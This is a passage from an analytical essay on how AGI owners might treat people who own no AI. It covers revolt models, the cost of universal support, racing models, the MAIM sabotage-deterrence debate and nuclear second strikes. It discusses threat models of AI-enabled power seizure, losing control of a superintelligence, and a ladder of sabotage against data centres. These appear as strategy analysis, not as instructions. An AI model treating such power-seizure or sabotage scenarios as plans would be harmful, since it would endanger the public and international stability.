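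Ross (2018) says in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that researchers still disagree considerably about how the curse works. That limits what we can infer about AI from oil. If oil keeps dictators in power because it pays for soldiers and bribes, AGI could do the same far more effectively. If oil does so mainly by making taxes unnecessary, a law requiring governments to fund themselves through ordinary taxes might help. The evidence supports the claim that rulers with an independent income are harder to remove, but it doesn't show that they generally let their people starve.

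### When revolt pays

Oman's history suggests that fear can make rulers generous even when they don't need anyone's work. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), give a simple condition for when people have something to gain from revolt. Let θ be the share of a country's income that goes to the rich, and let μ be the share that a revolution would destroy. Without a revolution, the poor receive 1 − θ. If they revolt and win, they take everything that is left, which is 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays if

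1 − μ > 1 − θ, or more simply, θ > μ.

If a revolution would destroy 30% of income, the poor have a reason to revolt once the rich take more than 30%. The rich can remove that reason by sharing more. But a crowd that has gone home can't easily gather again the next year to enforce the sharing, so if people doubt that it will last, the rich may have to give them the vote as well.

This condition assumes that a revolt always succeeds, and automated security forces would make success much less likely. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *p*, and the rebels get nothing if they fail. Revolting is then worth p(1 − μ) to the poor on average, so it pays only if

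θ > 1 − p(1 − μ).

The table keeps the assumption that a revolution would destroy 30% of income.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Revolt pays if the rich take more than | Smallest share that keeps the poor from revolting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 10% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Police drones and constant surveillance could push a country a long way down this table. The poor would be in a worse position than the table shows, because failed rebels usually lose their lives or freedom as well as their income, and because each person would prefer to let others take the risk. AGI could also raise μ. Peasants who seized an estate could farm it, but rebels who seized a data centre might find that the machines still obeyed only their old owners. A successful revolution would then destroy most of the income the rebels hoped to capture.

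AGI would probably increase the share that goes to the rich, which would give the poor more reason to revolt. People who have nothing may revolt even when their chances are tiny, so owners could face frequent revolts that almost never succeed.

Drago and Laine doubt that the Omani path would remain open, both because of the new weapons and because a ruler who buys off a rebellion can return to repression later. The second reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Elections have helped to solve this problem because a ruler needs the cooperation of officials and soldiers to ignore the result. If machines replaced them, a vote would constrain the ruler only to the extent that the machines were instructed to respect it.

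A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that AI could make it easier to turn legal control of an army into real control, because designers can build aligned machines that reliably follow the law, whereas human soldiers can betray a constitution. The same commenter doubts that a billionaire could secretly build a private army, because even today the government would step in if someone like Musk began making thousands of automated tanks. Another commenter answers that the danger lies in the government's own army, once officers have automated it and someone at the top wants to stay in power. This is the better answer, but the first commenter's point about legal control still holds for a country that decides whom its machines will obey before it buys them.

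### What outsiders could still withhold

An owner of AGI would at first still rely on factories and mines that belong to other people. Drago and Laine expect land, energy, computing power, factories and robots to keep their value after human work has lost its value. Outsiders who control some of these resources would have leverage if they could agree to stop supplying them and the owner could neither find substitutes nor seize them.

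Chip-making machinery comes closest to something that AI owners would need other people to provide and could not take by force. ASML's lithography machines contain parts from a very large number of suppliers and need regular servicing by specialists. If the Dutch government stopped sales and service, chip production would suffer even in countries that already had plenty of machines. An army could occupy ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, but it could not force thousands of engineers in many countries to do good work. AGI might eventually do that work. ASML took roughly two decades to turn its newest type of machine from a research project into a product. A million AI engineers would presumably be faster, but they would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

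Minerals give less leverage than their importance suggests. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and when it restricted exports in 2025, some Western car factories had to stop work within weeks. But China would itself be an owner of advanced AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. Drago and Laine put the value of its untapped minerals at more than $24 trillion, and report that an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Companies and armed groups have been able to get minerals the world needs from Congo without treating the people who live there well.

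Owners in the United States, China and Russia would need other countries even less for land and energy. Together, the three states have about a quarter of the world's land, huge reserves of coal and gas, and several sunny deserts. They could run a much larger economy than today's using only these resources.

This kind of leverage lasts only until owners have built their own supplies, which they would have strong reason to do quickly. Outsiders who waited until they were under attack to use it would probably be too late. They would do better to trade it early for something harder to take back, such as their own chips and a say in how owners use theirs.

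Legitimacy is harder to classify. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that capitalists, too, depend on the police to enforce their property claims, and argues that if economic interests alone decided who ruled, managers and workers would have taken the factories long ago. The commenter concludes that systems of power can survive long after they stop matching the strength of the people in them, and doubts that labour's 60% share of income keeps American democracy alive. The essay's author replies that comfortable workers don't revolt because they would risk their lives for an uncertain gain, whereas owners with AGI could push people aside through lobbying and small changes in the law, risking almost nothing at each step.

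Democracy wouldn't collapse on the day labour lost its value. Pensioners and disabled people have won support without being able to strike for it, partly through their votes and partly because others sympathised with them. The case that it would eventually collapse is stronger over several decades, since owners could keep testing how much they could get away with, and outsiders would have fewer and fewer ways to push back.

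### What it would cost to support everyone

Outsiders' safety depends much less on their leverage if supporting them costs owners almost nothing. Suppose owners gave each of the world's 8.2 billion people $10,000 a year, or about $27 a day, which is far more than much of the world lives on now. This would cost $82 trillion a year, about 71% of the current world output of $115 trillion. No group of owners could pay that out of today's economy, but the same payment would take about 7% of output if output grew tenfold, and 0.7% if it grew a hundredfold.

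That last figure also appears in the bottom row of the table on revolt. With the numbers chosen there, owners who feared a 1% chance of successful revolution would find it worth sharing 0.7% of output, which in an economy a hundred times larger is roughly $10,000 per person. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how little fear it would take to make very selfish owners pay for everyone to have a decent standard of living.

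People who could easily afford to support everyone else might still choose not to. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on aid. More than fifty years later only a handful meet it, and the United States gave about 0.2% in 2024. The people who would have benefited had no votes in the countries that would have paid. If American and Chinese AI owners had most of the world's income, most other people would be in the same position, since they live outside both countries. An American government might well support Americans and leave everyone else out.

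Output would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3% a year, and nearly 18 years at 30%, the rate some people expect after AGI. Machines might replace most workers long before then. After five years of 30% growth, supporting everyone would still take 19% of output, about the share rich countries now spend on pensions, health care and benefits combined. The most dangerous period may therefore be the early one, when people have lost their wages and supporting them is still expensive.

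Drago and Laine worry that competition would prevent even that spending, since a state that paid its people an income could fall behind rivals that did not. A rough calculation suggests that this problem, too, is worst at the beginning. Suppose an owner's economy grows 30% a year if it reinvests everything, and its growth rate falls in proportion to what it gives away. After 20 years of giving away 19% annually, it would be about 60% smaller than the economy of a rival that reinvested everything. If it gave away 0.7%, it would be about 3% smaller. Owners who fear one another might refuse to give away 19%, but a 3% difference in size would rarely decide a conflict.

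These sums hold only if $10,000 keeps buying what it buys today. Food, housing and electricity could become much more expensive if machines competed for the same land and energy, even while films and medical advice became almost free. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could happen, and that markets could stop supplying the goods people need because supplying AI systems is more profitable. A promise of money would then protect people less than a promise of food, or secure ownership of enough land to grow it.

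### Motives for harm

Saving money alone would be a poor reason for owners to commit mass killing, because they could simply stop supporting people, which would be far less dangerous than attacking them. Killing would be worth the risk only if it gained the owners something that neglect could not, such as land or safety.

Suppose that an owner who coexists peacefully with outsiders gives up a share *s* of everything it could otherwise have, and that trying to kill them would ruin the owner with probability *q*. The owner keeps 1 − *s* by leaving them alone and can expect 1 − *q* from attacking. An owner who cares only about its expected share therefore gains by attacking only if *q* is smaller than *s*. If coexistence means giving up 0.7%, the attack must have a more than 99.3% chance of not ruining the owner. Few owners could be that confident when the intended victims include nuclear-armed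 states. Most people would also give up 0.7% of an enormous fortune to avoid even a small chance of losing all of it.

Competition for land could make *s* much larger, because the growth that made it so cheap to support people could also make the land they live on extremely valuable. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If a hundredfold increase in output required a hundredfold increase in energy, and all of it came from solar panels that captured 20% of the sunlight, the panels would cover about 53 million square kilometres. That is more than a third of the Earth's land, and slightly more than all the farms and pastures in use today.

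There are ways around this. A richer economy may need less energy for each dollar of output, as rich countries already do, and owners could put panels in deserts or at sea, or build fusion reactors. Feeding everyone would also take far less land than farming uses now if people ate only plants. Poore and Nemecek estimated in 2018 that about a billion hectares would be enough, or roughly 7% of all land. But 7% is ten times the share of output in the earlier calculation, and owners who wanted to keep increasing output might resent leaving that much land for food.

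Scottish landlords faced a similar choice on a small scale. Around 1800, many in the western Highlands and islands made good money from kelp, a seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned, and they supported an 1803 law that made it harder for the tenants to emigrate. Kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, while sheep paid well. Landlords then evicted tenants in large numbers, and some paid for their passage to Canada. The landlords generally wanted the rent and did not want anyone to die, though some people did. The tenants could at least go to Canada or Glasgow, but outsiders would have nowhere to go if AI owners wanted land everywhere.

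Fear is the motive most likely to lead owners to kill deliberately, but if automated forces made revolt hopeless, owners would have little to fear from the people they had excluded. Some fear would remain because outsiders could become rivals. One reply to *The benevolence of the butcher* observes that owners can't just withdraw and trade among themselves, since the rest of the world would build its own AGI later unless the owners also took the natural resources. An owner who foresaw this might prefer to act early, but could do so by denying outsiders chips and inspecting their factories, which would leave them poor and powerless but alive. The danger of killing is greatest when outsiders are weak enough for owners to attack but could later recover and become rivals.

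Ideology can make people kill even when they lose by it. Nazi Germany murdered skilled Jewish workers while its arms factories were short of labour. But such regimes have targeted particular groups, and they needed a large following that the ideology promised to protect or enrich. An ideology that favoured killing nearly everybody would have had trouble finding supporters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit, too, depends on people, because ideas that harmed their own followers tended to disappear with them. If machines carried out the orders, such an ideology might need only a few dozen believers.

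Indifference requires the fewest assumptions, and it fits the past behaviour of powerful people best. Owners could buy up farmland and let the price of food rise without hating anyone, so evidence that they are likely to do this shouldn't count as evidence that they would collude in murder.

### Motives for restraint

Most people have at least a little sympathy for strangers, and a little would be enough if supporting the outsiders took only 0.7% of output. Sympathy would not have to be common among the owners, either. If five owners had equal shares of the enlarged economy, any one of them could support all the world's outsiders with 3.6% of its own income. The other four could be completely callous and nobody would have to go hungry, unless they stopped the fifth from helping. *The benevolence of the butcher* similarly concedes that growth might be so spectacular that nobody's greed could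 absorb it all.

The people who reach the top of governments and companies may have less sympathy than most, and power often makes it easier to avoid seeing the people one has harmed. Owners' sympathy might also be limited to their compatriots or the people they grew up with. Even this limited sympathy would make it hard to organise an attack on outsiders in general, because each owner would want exceptions, and the exceptions would soon include a large part of the world.

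Reputation gives owners a selfish reason to behave well. Rich people already spend a lot of money to be admired, and an owner who could have anything money can buy might value admiration even more. But an owner might care only about the opinion of other owners, or might use AI to make outsiders grateful for very little. Owners would also judge one another as possible partners, and one who had just killed billions of people for a small gain would look dangerous to the others.

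The most dependable selfish motive for treating outsiders well is probably insurance, because any owner could become an outsider. A company's founders could lose a vote, a president could lose an election or a civil war, and a rival could gain a decisive advantage over all of them. If an owner had a 5% chance of falling from power each year, the chance of falling within 20 years would be about 64%. An owner facing those odds would have good reason to pay a premium as small as 0.7% of income to keep outsiders safe and comfortable.

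This insurance works only if the next owner honours it. Former presidents live safely in countries where courts and customs protect them, and where their successors expect to need the same protection. An owner who thought he was about to win for good would not expect to need it, and would see no reason to keep protecting others.

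## How rivalry makes owners race, court outsiders and threaten sabotage

An owner who seemed about to win permanently would alarm his rivals, who could try to win first, gather allies or sabotage his project. Each response would affect people who own no AI.

### How much a lead is worth

Falling behind is more dangerous when the technology moves faster. If one owner is *L* months ahead and capability doubles every *T* months, its capability is 2^(L/T) times its rival's. A twelve-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles yearly, but eight times as capable if it doubles every four months.

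| Capability doubles every | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |

At a steady doubling time this ratio never changes, so the leader pulls further away only if its own progress speeds up first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suggest that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. With four-month doublings, a decade of progress would be a factor of about a billion, though a leader would run short of chips or electricity long before reaching it.

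Generals also can't count AI capability the way they count tanks. An AI that is eight times better by some measure might be able to find every enemy submarine, or none.

A state could also try to win more slowly, by outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about $30 trillion of the world's $115 trillion a year. If its economy grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would overtake all other countries combined in about four and a half years and be ten times their size after about fourteen. At the same growth rates, China, starting from about $20 trillion, would need nearly seven years to overtake everyone else, and Russia, starting from about $2.5 trillion, would need more than sixteen.

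But the other countries would have to keep growing at 3% all that time. If they reached 30% growth just one year after the United States, its share of world output would rise from 26% to 31% and stop there. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so several years of exclusive growth look unlikely unless the leader can deny its rivals chips as well as ideas. A slow climb would also give rivals plenty of warning. They have most reason to fear the quicker route, a sudden jump in research and then in weapons, because it is harder to stop, though less certain to work.

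### Why fear of losing produces a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this fear. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

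A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team therefore keeps cutting until *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

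s = μ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), which rises with more teams or more enmity. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the resulting chances for μ = 1, where the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, would only tie with the least capable team taking none.

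| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages depend on the chosen values, so they are not forecasts. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but without any information it has to consider that it may already be winning.

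Some later work suggests that secrecy is dangerous too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model of two firms by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for both to keep to a slower pace. Both results can be right, because the teams in the older model cannot make agreements and so use information about their rivals only to judge how fast they must go. Firms trying to slow down together need that information to check that the other is doing so.

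The model in *Racing to the Precipice* includes no outsiders. It counts a win as a success whether the winner uses its AI to cure diseases or to impoverish everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, which makes a disaster less likely in the model. But these measures would also produce a small group of owners on friendly terms, and outsiders would have reason to fear that group if its AI worked as intended.

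*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why shared danger might not slow owners down. If a catastrophe would hurt all sides equally, and is equally likely whoever builds the AI, then an owner faces the same expected loss from it whether it wins the race or comes second. The decision to race then depends only on how much better winning is than losing. This relies on the strong assumption that one owner's restraint would not make the catastrophe any less likely. If one owner's pause led the other to pause too, racing and pausing would no longer carry the same expected loss.

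Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models his proposal with two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pacing. But a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI itself.

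### Is the race a trap or a misunderstanding?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to states. Americans who want their country to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed about this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be a terrible idea.

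If superintelligence could defeat any army, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Losing control of a superintelligence would be as dangerous to the United States as losing the race. And if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the machine could overthrow American democracy. Keeping the work secret wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals would keep up if their spies could steal it and would have more reason to use force if they couldn't.

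Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to have the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, since it would otherwise contradict the text.) Let *p* be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

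10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

Each side would hold back if it saw an 11% chance that the other was acting in good faith, so even quite poor inspections could prevent a race. But this result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50% confident of the other's good faith. If winning alone were worth 12, each side would race whatever it believed about the other, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

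Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government does choose to build. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States did not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the United States would do better to wait.

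Their argument wrongly treats a state as one person. Katzke and Futerman count the end of American democracy as a loss to the United States, but a president who expected to command the AI might count it as a gain. So might the head of a company, and either could be overconfident about keeping the AI under control. For either of them, winning alone could easily be worth 12, even if it would be a disaster for nearly everyone else in the country.

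The race may also be partly imaginary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds plenty of racing talk in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a project modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, and Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper finds much less evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit if officials believe that regulation would hand victory to China. Even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

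That is somewhat reassuring, though China could be keeping its plans secret. Talk of a race can also start one, because Chinese leaders will feel threatened if they think the Americans believe in superintelligence and mean to use it, even if they don't believe in it themselves.

### What rivalry does for outsiders

Rivals need allies, so countries with something to offer can get help in return for their support. In 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it.

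Studies of foreign aid suggest that this kind of bidding was common. In *Foreign Aid: An Instrument for Fighting Communism?* (2007), Anne Boschini and Anders Olofsgård studied 17 donor countries from 1970 to 1997. In the 1970s and 1980s, these countries gave more aid when the Eastern bloc spent more on its military. In the 1990s that link disappeared. Rich countries' aid fell from 0.33% of their national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997, although domestic budget problems probably contributed.

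The United States also paid for votes on the United Nations Security Council. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it held one of the council's temporary seats. A typical developing country gained about $16 million a year, and about $45 million in years when the council was especially important. The data cover 1946 to 2001, so the effect is not purely a product of the Cold War, and it shows how much a great power will pay for an ally it needs at that moment.

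The aid went to governments and didn't always reach their people. Thad Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) examined sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only from 1987 onwards, as the Cold War was ending. Before then, a donor could hardly threaten to abandon a dictator who could turn to the other side. Competition between the superpowers thus made aid more generous and easier for bad rulers to keep.

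Rivalry also helped some people inside the superpowers. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation gave the Soviet Union material for propaganda.

Something similar has begun with AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and a few days later China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Both governments want other countries to depend on their technology. But owners of AGI would want fewer things from outsiders than the Cold War superpowers did. The Netherlands could sell its chip-making machines and the Gulf states could sell electricity and sites for data centres, but a poor country that once offered soldiers or cheap labour might have nothing to sell. The competition for outsiders would also stop if one owner won or the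 owners came to terms, so outsiders who relied on it would lose their protection when they most needed it.

Rivalry can also hurt outsiders badly. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed about 95,000 Americans and millions of Koreans, Chinese and Vietnamese. Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counted 64 secret and 6 open American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. AI owners who could not safely attack each other might fight over chip factories and mines in other people's countries. If machines did the fighting, the owners would lose even fewer of their own people.

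Resources that owners spend on a race are also unavailable to everyone else. The United States spent about 9% of its GDP on its military in 1968. That is a larger share than it would take to support everyone on Earth if the world economy were ten times its present size.

Haste is harder to measure, and Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Miles Brundage warns that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has built, so she thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage's argument is stronger, because a race gives each side good reasons to hide its progress, and a faster race would therefore probably not be more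 open. Haste is worst for outsiders, who, in the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, would suffer the disaster along with everyone else but have no chance of winning the prize for which the teams risk it.

### Mutual sabotage as a restraint

Fear of a rival's decisive advantage might restrain owners as well as drive them to race. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the threat of sabotage by rivals could deter a state from bidding for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

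Suppose one state tries to build a superintelligence on its own. Its rivals may die along with it if it loses control of the machine, and they will be at its mercy if it keeps control. Either way, they would prefer to stop the project while they still can, and they probably could, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A state that understands this will expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so has less reason to start.

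Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes the project fail in ways that could pass for ordinary faults.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

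They expect that states would rarely need to resort to physical attacks. Burying the data centres would offer limited protection, because hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. It could also take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas MAIM relies on rivals acting beforehand. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

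Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. Each side should know in advance how the other would escalate, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build data centres far from cities, and keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. They should agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also need a way to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs an ordinary chatbot. Inspectors could help, and AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site is following the rules. The two sides might even agree in advance to let each switch off the other's project.

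Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement to give states some years in which they could build a more dependable one, but not to last indefinitely.

### Whether the threat would work

Critics have raised serious objections, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of them. Some of their answers work better than others.

MAIM requires states to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they may not be able to. Satellites can count data centres but can't detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less computing power than they expected. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it. Spies close enough to watch a project could also steal from it, so spying meant as a safeguard would speed up the race.

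Even good spies would raise many false alarms. Suppose they watch 40 large projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. They recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 5% of the time. On average they would raise about two false alarms (5% of 39) and 0.9 correct ones, so about two thirds of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve it. Abandoning MAIM would indeed not make rivals easier to watch, but this doesn't show that states could monitor each other well enough for MAIM to work. A government that acted on the alarms in the example would mostly attack harmless projects.

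Other critics say that states have no clear line to enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is clear enough. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines, since American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. This argument is convincing for an attack on the power grid, which everybody would notice, but less so for AI research, which companies are automating bit by bit. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the widespread use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of an intelligence recursion. If each month's work is only a little more automated than the last, it will be hard to say when a rival crossed the line.

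David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that inspections would let states draw red lines earlier, leaving more room for error. The second point is stronger, because nobody has seen a recursion and the projections are therefore weak evidence.

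Sabotage may also cost too little to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Let *V* be the value of succeeding, let *K* be what sabotage costs a state on top of the success it misses, and let *q* be the chance that sabotage works. Racing is worth (1 − q)V − qK, compared with 0 for giving up, so the state should race unless

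q > V/(V + K).

If *K* is zero, sabotage deters only if it is certain. If *K* equals *V*, a chance of sabotage above 50% is enough. Wasted investment adds something to *K*, but probably very little compared with the value of ruling the world.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined racer, because the threat would force the racer to spend money on protection, push it towards less dangerous methods, and reveal its intentions to everyone else. That is reasonable, but it makes MAIM more a way to slow a race than to prevent one. To make *K* really large, rivals would have to threaten the actions at the top of the ladder, which risk war.

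Rehman and colleagues also worry that faulty intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and they call the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world is the coercive act and that preventing it is self-defence. They say a race would cause escalation anyway, and agreed steps would at least make it more predictable. The strength of this reply depends on what would happen without MAIM. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they think either might risk war if it saw the rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked war when it discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba.

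Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that what leaders believe matters as much as what the technology can do. A false belief that a rival was about to disarm them could still start a war. He lists concealment and stronger defences among the ways to discourage attacks on AI projects. This is a problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their projects exposed to attack. But even if a state fortified a data centre only to protect it, this could frighten rivals into attacking before the fortifications were complete.

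Finally, a project might be secret or spread over so many places that rivals could not stop it. The AI Frontiers essay counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models, some with several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings, and that its supply chain is fragile. Katzke and Futerman agree that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, but warn that this could change if developers learned to train models across many small sites or with far fewer chips. The reply is fairly strong today but likely to weaken as methods improve.

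Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also object that a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this doesn't matter, because the expectation of sabotage deters a racer no matter who would carry it out. That is true when the racer is deciding whether to start, but after an attack it might blame the wrong country, and the two could fight over something a third had done.

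### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

MAIM would suit the three powers very differently. The United States has the most computing power and the best models, so it has the most to lose from sabotage, and its open society and poorly guarded laboratories make it easier to spy on. An American government confident of its lead would be tempted to exempt itself from MAIM's restraints while expecting everyone else to follow them.

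China is close enough to the United States to keep up by copying, and its government can hide a project more easily than the American government can. China would probably gain from an arrangement that kept either side from pulling ahead. If it thought the United States was about to pull ahead, it would have to choose between racing harder and stopping the American project. Many of the chips both countries need come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

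Russia has very little computing power and almost no chance of winning, so sabotage makes more sense for it than racing. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a continued balance among several powers is worth 0.6, and domination by a rival is worth 0. If sabotage has a 50% chance of preserving the balance, it is worth 0.3. A country with a 60% chance of winning then does better by racing, one with a 30% chance would do equally well either way, and one with a 1% chance does better by sabotage. These figures are invented and leave out the risk of retaliation, which Russia's nuclear weapons would reduce, but the conclusion holds for any country whose chance of winning is small enough.

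Russia also has most of what it would need to sabotage a rival's AI work. In 2017 its military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

This gives Russia a place in any settlement between the United States and China that it would never get on the strength of its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. That comes close to giving every capable saboteur a veto, including countries that don't own advanced AI. Britain, Israel and North Korea all have skilled hackers, though none is a leading AI power. As long as data centres remain vulnerable, countries like these could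 harm owners who ignore them. That would change if the owners began to defend one another's data centres against everyone else.

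## Nuclear retaliation and what it protects

AI owners who combined against everyone else might protect their data centres from hackers and saboteurs, but nuclear missiles would be harder to stop. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and six of them would be outside a conspiracy of American, Chinese and Russian owners. Anyone who attacked one of those six would have to disarm it first or risk losing cities in retaliation.

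### Why surviving weapons matter most

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. A country with thousands of warheads lacks this ability if it keeps them all at three known bases, because an enemy can destroy the bases and then act without fear of nuclear retaliation. A country with 50 warheads on a submarine that nobody can find is much safer.

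For most of history, an army had to defeat another army before it could reach the people behind it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that nuclear weapons removed this step, because a missile can destroy a city while the army defending it is still undefeated. This helps weak countries most. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

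Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

The size of a second strike is roughly

warheads arriving = arsenal × share surviving × reliability × share penetrating defences.

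Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about as many as China. If 10% survive the attack, 80% of those work, and 50% of the working ones get past the enemy's defences, then 600 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24 warheads arrive. The table varies the percentages that survive and get past the defences, while keeping the arsenal size and reliability the same.

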